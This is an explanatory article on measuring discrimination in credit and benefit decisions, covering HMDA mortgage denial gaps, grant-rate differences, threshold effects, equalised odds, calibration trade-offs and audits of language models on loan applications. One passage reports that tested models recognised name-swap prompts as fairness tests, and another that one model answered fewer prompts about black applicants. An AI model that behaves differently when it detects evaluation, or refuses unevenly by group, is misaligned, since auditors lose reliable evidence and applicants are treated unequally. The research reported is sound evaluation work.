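The main proposal for Adult came from Ding and colleagues in 2021. Their software package, Folktables, builds similar datasets from the American Community Survey, which is also run by the Census Bureau but is much larger and more recent. *Underrepresentation, Label Bias, and Proxies* (2025) uses it alongside Adult and German credit. *Fair Play for Individuals, Foul Play for Groups* (2025) uses survey data from 2018, in which the user can set the income line (the median by default). It also uses a reconstructed Adult file that records income as an amount instead of a yes or no. An analyst can therefore report the gap at several cut-offs and see how much a result depends on the $50,000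 line. These files are better measured, but a high income is still not something an institution granted.

### Mortgage denial rates in the United States

The records that American lenders report under the Home Mortgage Disclosure Act (HMDA) are much closer to the data the measure was designed for, because they contain actual decisions on applications and the applicants' race. In June 2026 the FFIEC (2026), a council of US banking regulators, published the 2025 records of 4,782 institutions. *Denial Rates and Homeownership Rates by Race Ethnicity Sex and National Origin* (2025), from the consumer group NCLC, gives rates by race up to 2024, when lenders denied 27.4% of black applicants, 20.1% of Hispanic applicants and 14.0% of white applicants. With black applicants as the deprived community and white applicants as the favoured one, Disc is 13.4 percentage points.

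That figure includes loans to buy, renovate or improve a home. Narrower groups of loans give different gaps:

| Loans | Year | Black | White | Difference | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| All purposes, owner-occupied | 2024 | 27.4% | 14.0% | 13.4 points | 1.96 |
| All purposes, owner-occupied | 2023 | 28.5% | 14.5% | 14.0 points | 1.97 |
| Home purchase | 2024 | 18% | 9% | 9 points | 2.0 |
| Conventional home purchase | 2023 | 16.6% | 5.8% | 10.8 points | 2.86 |

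The first two rows come from NCLC. The third comes from *Inside the 2024 HMDA Data* in MBA NewsLink, a mortgage industry publication, and the last from the CFPB's *Summary of 2023 Data on Mortgage Lending*, which gives 12.0% for Hispanic white applicants and 9.0% for Asian applicants. Conventional loans have no government insurance or guarantee. In 2023 the ratio was almost 2 for all loans and almost 3 for conventional purchases, so anyone who quotes a racial gap in mortgage denials should state which loans it covers.

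The trend also depends on the measure. In NCLC's series, the difference between black and white applicants' denial rates was 16.4 percentage points in 2004, reached 22.8 in 2008 during the housing crash, and fell to 13.4 by 2024. The ratio of the two rates rose from 1.82 to 1.96 over the same two decades, because denial rates fell for both groups but by a slightly larger proportion for white applicants.

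These are raw rates, and the CFPB warns that the data cannot account for all the legitimate reasons for a denial. Part of the gap remains after some adjustment. *The Determinants of Mortgage Denial*, an analysis of 30 million applications, puts the remaining gap for black applicants at 7.8 percentage points when comparing applicants with the same lender and similar finances.

Denial is also only one way an application can end without a loan. *Racial Disparities in the Mortgage Application Process* (Meehan and Park, 2025) covers more than 37 million applications from 2018 to 2024 and distinguishes denials from incomplete files, withdrawals and approved loans that the applicant turned down. Black borrowers were 41% more likely than white borrowers to have incomplete applications, with characteristics of the applicant, loan, lender and neighbourhood held constant. In the 2025 data, about 40%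 of applications from non-Hispanic white borrowers and more than half of those from black borrowers did not end in a funded loan, according to MBA NewsLink's *The Mortgage Market Is Growing. Don't Confuse That With Recovery*.

A denial rate can miss such a difference. Suppose a lender receives 100 applications from each community and denies 10 in each. In the favoured community, 60 of the other applications lead to loans and 30 lapse. In the deprived community, 50 lead to loans and 40 lapse. Both denial rates are 10%, but the deprived community gets 10 fewer loans. If the analyst leaves out the lapsed applications, the rates become 14% and 17%. Such differences in counting may help explain why NCRC's *A Stagnant Mortgage Market, a Shrinking CRA* (2026), from a coalition of community lenders and housing groups, reports home-purchase denials steady at about 7%, while *The Determinants of Mortgage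 Denial* reports them rising from 12.2% to 15.7% in 2022 and 2023.

Meehan and Park treat applicants who don't state their race as a separate category. Dropping them could bias the measured gap, as missing replies do in a voluntary survey. HMDA data also omit people who never applied because a loan officer discouraged them or because they expected a refusal. If a lender talks the weakest potential applicants from a deprived community out of applying, its recorded denial rate for that community goes down.

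## Measuring discrimination in a classifier's predictions

For a classifier's predictions, Kamiran and Calders write the grant-rate difference as:

Disc(C, D) = P(C(X) = granted | X is favoured) − P(C(X) = granted | X is deprived)

Here X is a person in dataset D and C(X) is the outcome that classifier C predicts for that person.

### Testing on held-out records

A classifier's Disc depends on whose outcomes it predicts. A classifier may repeat the existing labels when it predicts outcomes for the records it learned from. For example, one that copies the label of the most similar record will usually find the person's own record, so its Disc will match the recorded gap, even if its predictions for new applicants would show a different one.

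Kamiran and Calders avoid this with ten-fold cross-validation. They divide the data into ten parts, train the classifier on nine, use it to predict the outcomes in the tenth, and repeat until every part has been the test part. Each person then has one prediction from a classifier that was not trained on their record. The analyst pools these predictions, counts DG, DR, FG and FR, and compares the two grant rates.

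The test part has to stay unaltered. Some methods for reducing discrimination change labels or resample people before training, and Kamiran and Calders apply them only to the nine training parts. If they altered the test part too, they would measure accuracy against changed labels, and Disc on a mix of applicants that differed from the real one.

The analyst should also compute Disc on the labels of the same test records. Otherwise, the analyst can't tell whether a 20-point gap in the predictions was already in the labels, was created by the classifier, or is what remains of a larger gap in the labels. Disc on the labels alone is not enough either, because it doesn't show any gap that the classifier adds.

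### How a classifier widens or narrows a gap

Suppose that income is the only useful attribute in the invented lender's records. The lender granted 80% of applications from people with high incomes and 40% of those from people with low incomes, and applied this standard equally to both communities:

| | Applicants | Granted in the records | Granted by the classifier |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deprived, high income | 100 | 80 | 100 |
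| Deprived, low income | 300 | 120 | 0 |
| Favoured, high income | 450 | 360 | 450 |
| Favoured, low income | 150 | 60 | 0 |

The most accurate rule is to grant every application from a person with a high income and reject all the others, which matches the records for 710 of the 1,000 people. Disc is 20 points in the records but 50 in the predictions, because 25% of deprived applicants and 75% of favoured ones have high incomes. The gap grows because a high income only raised the chance of approval in the records, whereas under the rule it decides the outcome. A classifier can also shrink the gap. If the lender had granted 51% of low-income applications, the most accurate rule would be to grant everything, and Disc would fall from 14.5 points in the records to zero in the predictions.

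Tests on real data have found shifts in both directions, though smaller ones:

| Data | Disc in the records | Classifier | Disc in the predictions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adult | 19.45 points | Kamiran and Calders' decision tree | 16.48 points |
| Adult | 19.45 points | Zhang and Ntoutsi's streaming tree | 22.59 points |
| Census | 7.63 points | Zhang and Ntoutsi's streaming tree | 6.84 points |

A decision tree sorts people by a series of questions about their attributes. Zhang and Ntoutsi's baseline is a streaming version, not yet modified to reduce discrimination, that predicts the outcome for each new record and then learns from it. Its total therefore includes early predictions from a tree that had learned from very few people, whereas Kamiran and Calders' tree always learned from nine tenths of the data. The learning algorithms differ too, so the test procedure may explain only part of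 the 6-point difference on Adult.

Zhang and Ntoutsi's counts for women suggest how the gap on Adult widened. Of the 16,192 women, one of their two trees (the baseline and the modified version) put 837 in the high-income class and the other put 1,050. These rates are 5% and 6%, while about 11% of the women in the data have high incomes. The baseline's Disc was 22.59 points, so it must have put 28% or 29% of men in that class, compared with about 30% in the data. It missed high earners of both sexes, but it cut the women's rate almost in half and the men's only slightly.

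### Discrimination from data without any

A classifier's predictions can show a gap between groups even when its training data has none. Liu and colleagues give an example with two women and two men, in which one woman and one man had the good outcome. The only other attribute is a performance rating, which is high for the successful woman and low for the other three people. A classifier that learns to grant people with a high rating is right about three of the four, but it grants one of the two women and neither man. Disc is zero in the data and 50 points in the predictions, in the women's favour. This small example doesn't show how often the problem occurs, but its cause is realistic, since an attribute may predict success well in one group and poorly in another.

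Liu and colleagues also prove that a perfect classifier repeats the gap in its data. The number of mistakes an imperfect classifier makes limits how far its gap can move from the one in the data, so their conclusion that the two are independent is too strong. If a classifier gets 50 of the invented lender's 1,000 decisions wrong, the gap can change by at most 50/400, or 12.5 points, when all the mistakes concern the smaller, deprived community. Disc then lies between 7.5 and 32.5 points at 95% accuracy. For Kamiran and Calders' tree on Adult, which is 86% accurate, the same calculation allows a shift of up to 42 points, so in practice a good accuracy figure does little to narrow the possible range of disc.

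### Removing the sensitive attribute

Many financial firms have tried to prevent discrimination by leaving the sensitive attribute out of their models. *Algorithmic fairness in the financial sector* (Chhun, Fliche and Uri, 2026), a discussion paper from the French financial supervisor, calls this approach largely obsolete because AI models can reconstruct the attribute from other variables.

Kamiran and Calders tested the approach by training a decision tree on unaltered data, once with the sensitive attribute and once without it:

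| Dataset | Disc with the sensitive attribute | Disc without it |
|---|---|---|
| German credit | 11.09% | 9.32% |
| Census Income | 16.48% | 16.65% |
| Communities and Crime | 40.14% | 38.07% |
| Dutch 2001 census | 34.91% | 17.92% |

The Adult data are also called Census Income. Communities and Crime describes 1,994 American communities instead of individuals. Each community is classed as more violent or less violent and grouped by whether its share of black residents passes a cut-off. In the Dutch census data, the groups are men and women, and the good outcome is a high-level occupation.

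Removing the attribute made a large difference only in the Dutch data, where it halved the gap to 18 points. On Adult the gap grew slightly, which is unsurprising because another column identifies people as husbands or wives. The German data has only 1,000 records, so the decrease there could come from fewer than ten changed predictions. These results illustrate the redlining effect. Kamiran and Calders reduced the gap on Adult by also removing the attributes most closely correlated with sex, but this made the predictions less accurate.

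Liu and colleagues expect the effect when past outcomes are unevenly spread across the groups. An attribute that merely stands in for group membership then improves accuracy, and the classifier reproduces the unevenness through it. When outcomes are evenly spread, the attribute does little to predict them, so the classifier is less likely to rely on it.

*Algorithmic Fairness as a Risk-Management Problem in Banking and Insurance* (Alcarva, 2026) compared two models on 20,000 applications to a digital lender in southern Europe, excluding sensitive attributes, and found a larger gap in grant rates with the more powerful model. With logistic regression, a simple statistical model, the grant rate of a marginalised ethnic and socioeconomic group was 0.67 times that of the other applicants. With a neural network, which can pick up more complicated patterns, the ratio fell to 0.58. The neural network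 was also better at telling defaulters from other borrowers, with an AUC of 0.792 against 0.734. If the other applicants' grant rate were 80%, the two ratios would mean gaps of about 26 and 34 percentage points.

However, a more powerful model is not necessarily more discriminatory. When Alcarva reweighted the training records to offset the imbalance between the groups, the ratio rose to 0.85 and AUC fell by 1.1 points.

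### Moving the threshold

As with the ten job applicants, every one of these figures also depends on the threshold if the classifier produces scores. Suppose that a classifier scores the invented lender's 1,000 applicants from 0 to 100, and that the lender considers five possible thresholds:

| Threshold | Deprived granted (of 400) | Favoured granted (of 600) | Disc | Grant-rate ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
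| 80 | 40 (10%) | 180 (30%) | 20 points | 0.33 |
| 70 | 100 (25%) | 300 (50%) | 25 points | 0.50 |
| 60 | 200 (50%) | 420 (70%) | 20 points | 0.71 |
| 50 | 300 (75%) | 510 (85%) | 10 points | 0.88 |
| 40 | 360 (90%) | 570 (95%) | 5 points | 0.95 |

Disc is largest at intermediate thresholds and shrinks towards zero as the lender approaches granting loans to everyone or no one. Thresholds of 80 and 60 give the same Disc, although at 80 a deprived applicant is only a third as likely to get a loan as a favoured one. If a lender raised its threshold from 50 to 70 in a recession, Disc would rise from 10 to 25 points without any retraining of the classifier.

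Two classifiers are comparable only if they grant about the same number of loans. Otherwise, one may appear fairer because it grants more of them. Kamiran and Calders assume that a classifier should approve roughly the same share of people as have positive labels, which suits a bank with a fixed amount to lend.

An analyst who wants a measure that doesn't depend on the threshold can compute the AUC between the two communities from scores instead of outcomes. Here the AUC is 0.65, counting scores in the same band as ties. It would be 0.5 if the two communities' scores were distributed alike. However, the AUC describes the scores, and applicants are affected only by the threshold the lender uses.

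A lender could also set a different threshold for each community. Thresholds of 50 for the deprived community and 60 for the favoured one would give grant rates of 75% and 70%, and a Disc of −5 points. Kamiran and Calders avoid such rules because using the sensitive attribute in each decision can amount to reverse discrimination and expose the lender to legal claims.

### Changing only the applicant's race or name

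Large language models, the programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, can also classify credit applications. The user describes an application in a written instruction, called a prompt, and asks the model to approve or deny it. Chhun and colleagues report that the financial sector does not yet use generative AI on a large scale for such decisions, and that methods for testing ordinary predictive models cannot be applied directly to generative AI.

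Researchers have mostly tested language models by writing two versions of the same application that differ only in the applicant's race, or in a name that suggests it, and comparing the decisions. Suppose a model approves 630 of 1,000 applications in both versions, 70 only when the applicant is white, 10 only when the applicant is black, and 290 in neither. The gap in approval rates is (70 − 10)/1,000, or 6 points. Only the 80 applications with different decisions contribute to the gap, so its 95% margin of error is about 1.7 points either way. With two separate groups of 1,000 applicants and the same approval rates of 70% and 64%, the margin would be about 4 points.

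A changed-attribute test shows whether the attribute itself changes the decision, which is close to the legal idea of direct discrimination, while Disc compares the applicants that each community really has, including their differences in income and credit history. After Kamiran and Calders removed sex, their tree for the Dutch census would pass the test perfectly, because changing sex could not alter its predictions, but its Disc was still 17.92 points. Conversely, if a classifier takes five points off every deprived applicant's score, but those applicants would otherwise score five points higher on average than the others, Disc may be zero even though the test detects the penalty.

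Automated mortgage approval in the United States shows the first of these patterns. According to the working paper *How Much Does Racial Bias Affect Mortgage Lending?*, the race-blind systems used in government-backed lending approve minority applicants less often than white applicants. The minority applicants tend to have lower credit scores and to borrow more relative to the value of the home. Because these systems do not receive the applicant's race, changing it on an application would not affect their decisions.

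In slides for a January 2026 conference, Bowen, Price and colleagues (2026) report the interest rates that a language model suggested for 1,000 real loans. When the prompt did not state the borrower's race, the suggested rates were on average 0.30 percentage points higher for black borrowers. Adjusting for credit score, debt and loan size relative to the home's value reduced the difference to 0.06 points, which was not statistically significant. When the prompt stated the borrower's race, the adjusted difference was 0.43 points.

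Changing one attribute can also produce an unlikely applicant. *Do Fair Models Reason Fairly?* (2026) points out that race correlates with ZIP code because of segregation, so changing only the race on an application may produce a combination that is rare in the population. It instead compares each applicant with a real person from the other group whose finances are similar. This avoids improbable combinations, but the two people may still differ in ways the data do not record.

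### Results for language models

Bowen, Stein and colleagues (2024), in *Measuring and Mitigating Racial Disparities in LLMs*, took 1,000 real mortgage applications and wrote six versions of each, one for every combination of two races and three credit scores. OpenAI's GPT-4 Turbo approved the black versions 8.5 percentage points less often than the white ones. Lowering a white applicant's credit score by about 120 points had the same effect. Among applicants with low scores, the gap was 13.3 percentage points. Across the models for which the researchers could estimate a gap in approvals, it was equivalent on average to a drop of about 52 points in credit score.

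Stating an applicant's race outright is unrealistic, since a lender would not normally give it to the model. When Bowen and colleagues instead used names that most Americans associate with black or white people, GPT-4 Turbo's approval gap was only 1.3 points.

Approval rates can miss part of the difference in treatment. Meta's smallest model in the experiment approved every application, so its approval gap was zero, but it still suggested higher interest rates for black applicants. Anthropic's Claude 3 Opus answered nearly all the prompts about white applicants but only 74% of those about black applicants. When it did answer, it approved black applicants 9.8 percentage points less often. An analyst has to decide whether to count refusals as rejections, which would make the gap much larger.

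Later tests with names have found little or no difference between groups. Tripathy and Buckmann (2026), in *Fair outputs, Biased Internals*, used 1,500 pairs of mortgage applications that differed only in the name and found no gap in approval rates for the open-weight models they tested. Vohra and Ravikiran (2026), in *The Audit Decides the Verdict*, ran the broadest recent test in September 2026, on Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 5, OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Terra, Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro and two open-weight models, Qwen3.5 and Kimi K3. They put 40 pairs of names on 12 invented profiles each for hiring, lending and medical triage, and asked the models to rate, accept or reject, and rank them. None of the 36 differences they had planned to examine was significant after correction for the number of tests. In lending, the models rated applications with black names 0.045 points higher on a five-point scale,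 which was not significant after that correction.

That is good evidence against a large effect of names in these five models. It is weaker evidence against small effects, because the lending test could reliably detect only differences of 0.13 places or more in the rankings, about twice the largest difference an earlier study found in decisions on charitable aid. Names are also a weak signal of race, and the lending test used only 12 profiles.

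The models may also recognise such tests. When Vohra and Ravikiran showed them four applications that were identical except for the names, the models always ranked them equally. In a separate session, the models described 89% of these prompts as tests of fairness or bias. Vohra and Ravikiran therefore relied on rankings of applications that also differed in quality, which the models described as fairness tests only 2% of the time. They found that being listed first improved an applicant's position by 0.11 places, an effect at least comparable to that of any name.

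The results were very different when the signal was the neighbourhood. In *Hidden in the Reasons*, Agarwal, Wilson and colleagues (2026) took 8,373 real mortgage applications from neighbourhoods with many black, Hispanic or Asian residents. They gave each application to four small open-weight models twice, once as recorded and once with the neighbourhood's figures replaced by those of a mostly white one in the same metropolitan area. The average gap in denial rates was 12.0 percentage points for Llama-3.1-8B, 8.8 for a version of it adapted to finance, 4.1 for Qwen2.5-7B and 0.6 for Mistral-7B. The largest gap, for Hispanic neighbourhoods in New York, was 20.6 points.

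These gaps probably overstate what a lender would see. The prompts lacked credit scores and savings, so the neighbourhood figures had more influence, and real lenders had denied all the applications. The researchers also changed the neighbourhood's relative income along with its minority share, although they matched the income to within 10%. But their findings on Mistral show again that similar approval rates can hide differences. Mistral denied both versions almost equally often, yet when it denied both, it gave an average of 3.47 reasons for applications from Hispanic neighbourhoods in New York and 2.56 for the white versions.

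The wording of the prompt can matter as much as the choice of model. Telling GPT-4 Turbo to "use no bias" eliminated its gap in approvals and cut its gap in interest rates by about 60%. Agarwal and colleagues reduced Llama-3.1-8B's gap from 12.0 to 5.6 points by telling it to ignore the neighbourhood's demographics, but telling it to act as a fair-lending examiner raised the gap to 14.1. A lender that tests one prompt therefore hasn't measured discrimination under a different prompt it later deploys.

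## Comparing errors among people with the same true outcome

Disc depends only on who gets a loan or a benefit. The main objection to it is that it doesn't account for whether rejected applicants would have repaid, or whether a claimant was entitled to the money. Hardt, Price and Srebro (2016), in *Equality of Opportunity in Supervised Learning*, argue that requiring equal grant rates fails in two ways. A lender can equalize grant rates by choosing good borrowers in one community and approving the same share of the other almost blindly, which can easily happen if it has little data on the second community. And if the communities repay at different rates, the requirement rules out even a classifier that never makes a mistake. Hardt and colleagues therefore compare people who have the same true outcome.

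### True and false positive rates

The true positive rate is the share of people who get a loan among those who would repay it. The false positive rate is the share who get a loan among those who would default. Equalised odds requires both rates to be the same in the two communities. Equal opportunity requires only the true positive rate to be the same, so that people who would repay have the same chance of a loan in either community.

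Suppose that 200 of the invented lender's 400 deprived applicants would repay, and 420 of its 600 favoured ones. A perfect classifier grants exactly those loans. Disc is 20 points, yet the classifier makes no errors and satisfies equalised odds. Each of the 48 swaps that bring Disc to zero gives a loan to a deprived applicant who would default and refuses one to a favoured applicant who would repay:

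| | Perfect classifier | After 48 swaps |
|---|---|---|
| Grant rate, deprived | 50% | 62% |
| Grant rate, favoured | 70% | 62% |
| True positive rate, deprived | 100% | 100% |
| True positive rate, favoured | 100% | 88.6% (372 of 420) |
| False positive rate, deprived | 0% | 24% (48 of 200) |
| False positive rate, favoured | 0% | 0% |
| Accuracy | 100% | 90.4% |

The lender now rejects 11.4% of the favoured applicants who would repay. It could also reach the same grant rates by drawing 248 deprived applicants at random. About 124 of them would repay, so the deprived community's true positive rate would be only 62%. Disc is zero in both cases because the four counts are the same.

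Equal accuracy in both communities doesn't rule out discrimination. A classifier could be right about 90% of applicants in each, but make all its mistakes in the deprived community by rejecting 40 of the 200 people who would repay, and all its mistakes in the favoured one by lending to 60 of the 180 who would default. *Rethinking Fairness Metrics for Multi-Class and Multi-Group Assessment* (2026) makes the same point with a loan example, in which equalised odds reveals severe discrimination against women.

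Readers have to check which outcome a paper treats as positive. *Beyond Aggregate Calibration* (2026), a study of credit default prediction and income, treats default as positive, so its true positive rate is the share of defaulters the model catches. A high rate there helps the lender, whereas in Hardt and colleagues' version it helps the applicant. In a fraud check, a false positive is an innocent claimant the agency flags.

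### The accuracy cost of equal grant rates

Kamiran and Calders give a formula for the loss of accuracy in the table. If a perfect classifier must keep the number of loans fixed, the smallest possible loss is

2 × (deprived share) × (favoured share) × (reduction in Disc)

where the shares are each community's part of all applicants. For the lender this is 2 × 0.4 × 0.6 × 0.20 = 9.6%, which matches the fall from 100% to 90.4%. If the number of loans can change, the smallest loss is the smaller community's share times the reduction in Disc, or 8%. The lender would make 80 extra loans to deprived applicants who would default, and reject nobody who would repay.

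An imperfect classifier loses less accuracy, because some of the predictions the lender changes were already wrong. If the lender changes predictions at random within each community, the expected loss is the figure above multiplied by (2 × accuracy − 1). For a classifier that is 80% accurate, the loss falls from 9.6 points to about 5.8. A lender with scores can reduce the loss further by changing the decisions closest to the threshold. In Kamiran and Calders' tests on the Adult data, this reduced accuracy considerably less than random changes did.

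### The FICO study

The best-known comparison of these criteria on credit data dates from 2016 and uses scores from 2003. Hardt and colleagues took 301,536 TransUnion TransRisk scores, which they treat as FICO scores, the most familiar American credit scores. They counted people as defaulters if they fell at least 90 days behind on any account in the next 18 to 24 months. They then imagined a lender that breaks even when 82% of its borrowers don't default. For this lender, a loan to a defaulter costs about 4.6 times as much as turning away a good borrower (82/18). They calculated its profit under five rules for setting thresholds for Asian, black, Hispanic and white people:

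| Rule | Share of maximum profit |
|---|---|
| Most profitable threshold for each race | 100% |
| One threshold for everyone | 99.3% |
| Equal opportunity | 92.8% |
| Equalised odds | 80.2% |
| Equal grant rates | 69.8% |

With one threshold for everyone, black people who would not default found it much harder to qualify than white or Asian people who would not default. Equal grant rates reversed this. Equal opportunity cost the lender 7.2% of its profit, less than a quarter of the cost of equal grant rates. Equalised odds was expensive because the scores predicted default less well for minorities. A lender that must have the same error rates for everyone has to be as inaccurate for every group as it is for the group it predicts worst. It also has to use a lottery to decide which applicants with scores between two thresholds get loans.

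These percentages would not carry over to a lender today, because the scores are old and because the study counts default on any account, which is much more common than default on a particular new loan. At a score of 620, a common cut-off for the best loan terms, the rates were 18% for any account and about 2% for a new loan. Whatever the data, though, equal opportunity never costs a lender more than equalised odds, because any classifier that satisfies equalised odds also satisfies equal opportunity. Every rule in the table except the single threshold uses the applicant's race, which American lenders may not do, so the study estimates the cost of the criteria but does not propose them as policies.

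The cost ratio also shows why accuracy is a poor guide to financial cost. At a ratio of 4.6 to 1, the invented lender's 48 swaps cost as much as turning away about 267 good borrowers. The 80 extra loans cost as much as turning away about 364, even though the loans reduce accuracy less than the swaps do.

### Why calibration and equal error rates conflict

A score is calibrated if it means the same thing in each group. For example, 80% of people with a score of 80% repay, whether they belong to the deprived group or the favoured one. This condition was central to a dispute in 2016 over COMPAS, a score that American courts use to predict whether defendants will reoffend. ProPublica, a news organisation, found that among defendants who did not reoffend, the score labelled black defendants as high risk nearly twice as often as white defendants. Northpointe, the developer, replied that a high-risk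 label was equally reliable for both groups. *Fair prediction with disparate impact* (Chouldechova, 2017) found that both were correct. In the data, 51% of black defendants and 39% of white defendants reoffended, and when groups reoffend at different rates, an imperfect score that is equally reliable for both must have different error rates.

Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan (2016), in *Inherent Trade-Offs in the Fair Determination of Risk Scores*, prove a similar result for scores, and the argument is short. Let p be the share of a community that would repay, y the average score of those who would repay, and x the average score of those who would default, with scores between 0 and 1. The community's average score is then py + (1 − p)x. If the score is calibrated, this average must equal p, because each score equals the share of people with that score who repay. Rearranging gives

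x = (1 − y) × p/(1 − p)

For the deprived community p is 0.5, so x = 1 − y. For the favoured community p is 0.7, so x = 2.33 × (1 − y). If x and y are the same in both communities, both equations can hold only when y = 1 and x = 0, meaning the score predicts every outcome perfectly. With an imperfect score, at least one of the averages must differ between the communities. If the communities repaid at the same rate, the two equations would be identical, and both averages could match even with an imperfect score. Kleinberg and colleagues also show that the conditions can hold approximately only if prediction is nearly perfect or the repayment rates are nearly equal.

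Chouldechova's version applies to decisions. It uses the positive predictive value (PPV), which is the share of granted applicants who repay:

false positive rate = p/(1 − p) × (1 − PPV)/PPV × true positive rate

Suppose that an imperfect classifier grants the usual 200 deprived and 420 favoured applications, and that 80% of the loans in each community are repaid:

| | Loans | Repaid | True positive rate | False positive rate |
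|---|---|---|---|---|
| Deprived community | 200 | 160 | 80% (160 of 200) | 20% (40 of 200) |
| Favoured community | 420 | 336 | 80% (336 of 420) | 47% (84 of 180) |

Equal opportunity holds, and loans to the two communities are equally safe. But favoured applicants who would default are more than twice as likely to get a loan as deprived applicants who would default. If the lender lowered the favoured community's false positive rate to 20% without making its loans less safe, it could make only 36 bad loans and 144 good ones there, and would reject about two thirds of the applicants who would repay. Moving a common threshold doesn't close the gap in error rates either. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) simulated a calibrated score for 20,000 people in two groups with base rates of 50% and 30%, and the gap remained at every threshold.

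Equal grant rates conflict with equalised odds too. If both communities have the same true and false positive rates, then

Disc = (difference in repayment rates) × (true positive rate − false positive rate)

With rates of 80% and 20%, the invented lender's Disc would be 0.20 × 0.60, or 12 points. It could be zero only if the lender granted loans at the same rate to people who would default and people who would repay. *The Pokémon Theorem* (Smola and Smola, 2026) proves that when base rates differ, a useful but imperfect score can satisfy at most one of these conditions: the same distribution of scores in both groups, the same error rates, and the same meaning for each score.

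Their main theorem is that no finite list of such tests can certify that a classifier is fair, because if the two groups' data differ at all, the classifier will fail some further test. That is a good reason to distrust certificates of fairness, but the theorem counts almost any difference between the groups' averages as a failed test, including differences nobody would call unfair. Failing some test is therefore not in itself evidence of discrimination.

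Calibration also doesn't guarantee that loans to the two communities are equally safe once the lender applies a threshold. Suppose the lender grants loans to applicants with scores of 60% and above. Of the 200 deprived borrowers, 150 have a score of 60% and 50 have a score of 90%. Of the 420 favoured borrowers, 120 have a score of 60% and 300 have a score of 90%. The scores are calibrated, but 67.5% of the deprived borrowers repay, compared with 81.4% of the favoured ones. *Fair Decisions from Calibrated Scores* (Benger and Ligett, 2026) shows how to equalise such rates, but the method needs each applicant's group and may decide some cases at random.

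### When the true outcome is biased or missing

All these error measures rely on a true outcome, which a lender or agency may not have. Suppose that 62% of each of the invented lender's communities would repay, and that the labels showing 200 good deprived applicants and 420 good favoured ones only record its own past decisions. A classifier that copies the labels has no errors according to the data and satisfies equalised odds, but it rejects 48 deprived applicants who would repay and lends to 48 favoured applicants who would default. Disc does reveal the problem, at 20 points. The 48 swaps that looked like 96 mistakes could now be 96 corrections, raising true accuracy from 90.4% to 100% while measured accuracy falls from 100% to 90.4%.

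This is the strongest argument for grant rates, and Hardt and colleagues accept its premise, warning that the recorded outcome may be unreliable or biased. Repayment records are less vulnerable to a loan officer's prejudice, but they lack the outcomes of rejected applicants, so the lender cannot calculate the true positive rate without assumptions about whether those applicants would have repaid. Calculating grant rates requires none of this information. But treating a Disc of zero as the fair result also assumes that the communities would repay at about the same rate, which is true in the example only by stipulation.

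Even reliable outcome data do not show why a gap exists. Hardt and colleagues demonstrate this with two situations. In one, the best score combines an applicant's financial activity with a feature that only indicates their group, such as the language they speak at home. In the other, the best score depends only on wealth, which differs between the groups and directly affects repayment. Only the first looks like profiling, but groups, scores and outcomes have exactly the same joint distribution in both. Therefore, no measure based only on these three, including Disc and the error rates, can distinguish the two situations.

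### Noisy scores and thin credit files

A calibrated score can also put a community at a disadvantage by being less informative about its members. Suppose that 70% of each community would repay and that the lender requires an 80% chance of repayment. The favoured applicants' credit files divide them into two halves, of which 90% and 50% would repay. The deprived applicants' files are so thin that everyone gets a score of 70%. The lender grants half of the favoured applications and none of the deprived ones, although the scores are calibrated and the communities are equally creditworthy. (If it required only a 60% chance, all the deprived applicants would get loans, so noise does not always hurt the group with the thin files.)

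In *How Costly is Noise?*, Blattner and Nelson (2021) looked for this problem in American mortgage lending, using credit records for 50 million people. To estimate whether rejected applicants would have defaulted, they checked whether those people fell 90 days behind on other debts, such as credit cards and car loans, within two years. Credit scores predicted default less well for disadvantaged applicants. AUC, the chance that a borrower who repays has a better score than one who defaults, was 7% lower for minority applicants than for others and 9% lower for people in the lowest quarter of incomes.

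Blattner and Nelson trained separate models for each group and gave minority applicants more weight in the training data, but neither step closed much of the gap in precision. Differences in credit files, such as few loans, a short history or past defaults, explained about half of it. In a simulated mortgage market, making the scores equally precise cut the gap in approval rates by about half. That estimate depends on the assumptions of their economic model, and they had to infer minority status from names and addresses. But the mechanism is plausible, and it can perpetuate itself because people whom lenders reject build up less credit history.

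A lender cannot dismiss a gap in grant rates just by showing that its scores are calibrated. Referring uncertain cases to a person may not resolve concerns about discrimination either. *Unequal Uncertainty* (2025) points out that noisier credit histories would lead a system to flag some groups' applications as uncertain more often, and asks whether this could itself be unlawful discrimination.

### Choosing between the measures

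American lenders have tested for discrimination for decades, and many still rely on measures that don't use true outcomes. Black, Bogen and colleagues (2026), in *The Fair Lending Model*, interviewed 35 engineers, lawyers, regulators and outside vendors. The tests they described included grant-rate ratios and the standardised difference between the groups' average scores. One institution instead compared its model's predicted default rates for each group with past default rates, and considered the model low-risk if it did not widen the historical gap between groups. This roughly checks calibration, but it doesn't correct for any discrimination that contributed to the past defaults. Interviewees said that regulators had given no concrete guidance on which measure to use.

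Lenders also disagreed about how much predictive performance to give up for a smaller gap. Some searched thousands of models for the least discriminatory one within 1–2% of the best performance. At others, modellers would not accept any loss, and one interviewee had heard them argue that a change of 0.000001 in AUC mattered.

The choice of measure can change which group appears to be at a disadvantage. Coots, Bartlett and colleagues (2025), in *Algorithmic Bias in Lending*, audited 79,251 personal loans that an American online platform made in 2019. They reasoned that a lender that prices risk correctly should earn about the same from every group, so they compared profits. Loans to black borrowers returned 7.7% a year, against 8.3% to 8.8% for white, Hispanic and Asian borrowers. Loans to men returned 8.3% and loans to women 9.1%. By this standard, black borrowers got favourable prices and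 women unfavourable ones. Their reconstruction of the platform's risk model, which did not use race or gender, underestimated black borrowers' risk of default and slightly overestimated women's.

Adding race and gender to the model corrected the calibration but barely improved its ranking of borrowers (AUC rose from 0.665 to 0.667). It would have lowered black applicants' approval rate by 3 percentage points and raised women's by 1.5. The correction would therefore increase Disc for a lender that already approves black applicants less often. Using race this way would also be illegal. The audit can also miss discrimination, as Coots and colleagues acknowledge. If a lender rejected some minority applicants at random and priced the remaining loans fairly, profits would look equal across groups.

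People outside the industry may prefer other measures. In *I think this is fair* (2025), a study of a credit system, the 26 participants often chose complex measures that account for individual circumstances, whereas AI experts tend to choose equal grant rates. One participant chose equal opportunity for foreign workers and a different measure for gender.

*Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* suggests choosing which error rate to compare by the harm each error does. Missed cases may matter most when a screening test only triggers a second look, while for detention the main concern is holding people who would not have offended. On that reasoning, a benefits agency should compare true positive rates, because refusing someone who is entitled can leave them without income. To do this, it needs a reliable record of who was entitled, which a file of past refusals does not provide.

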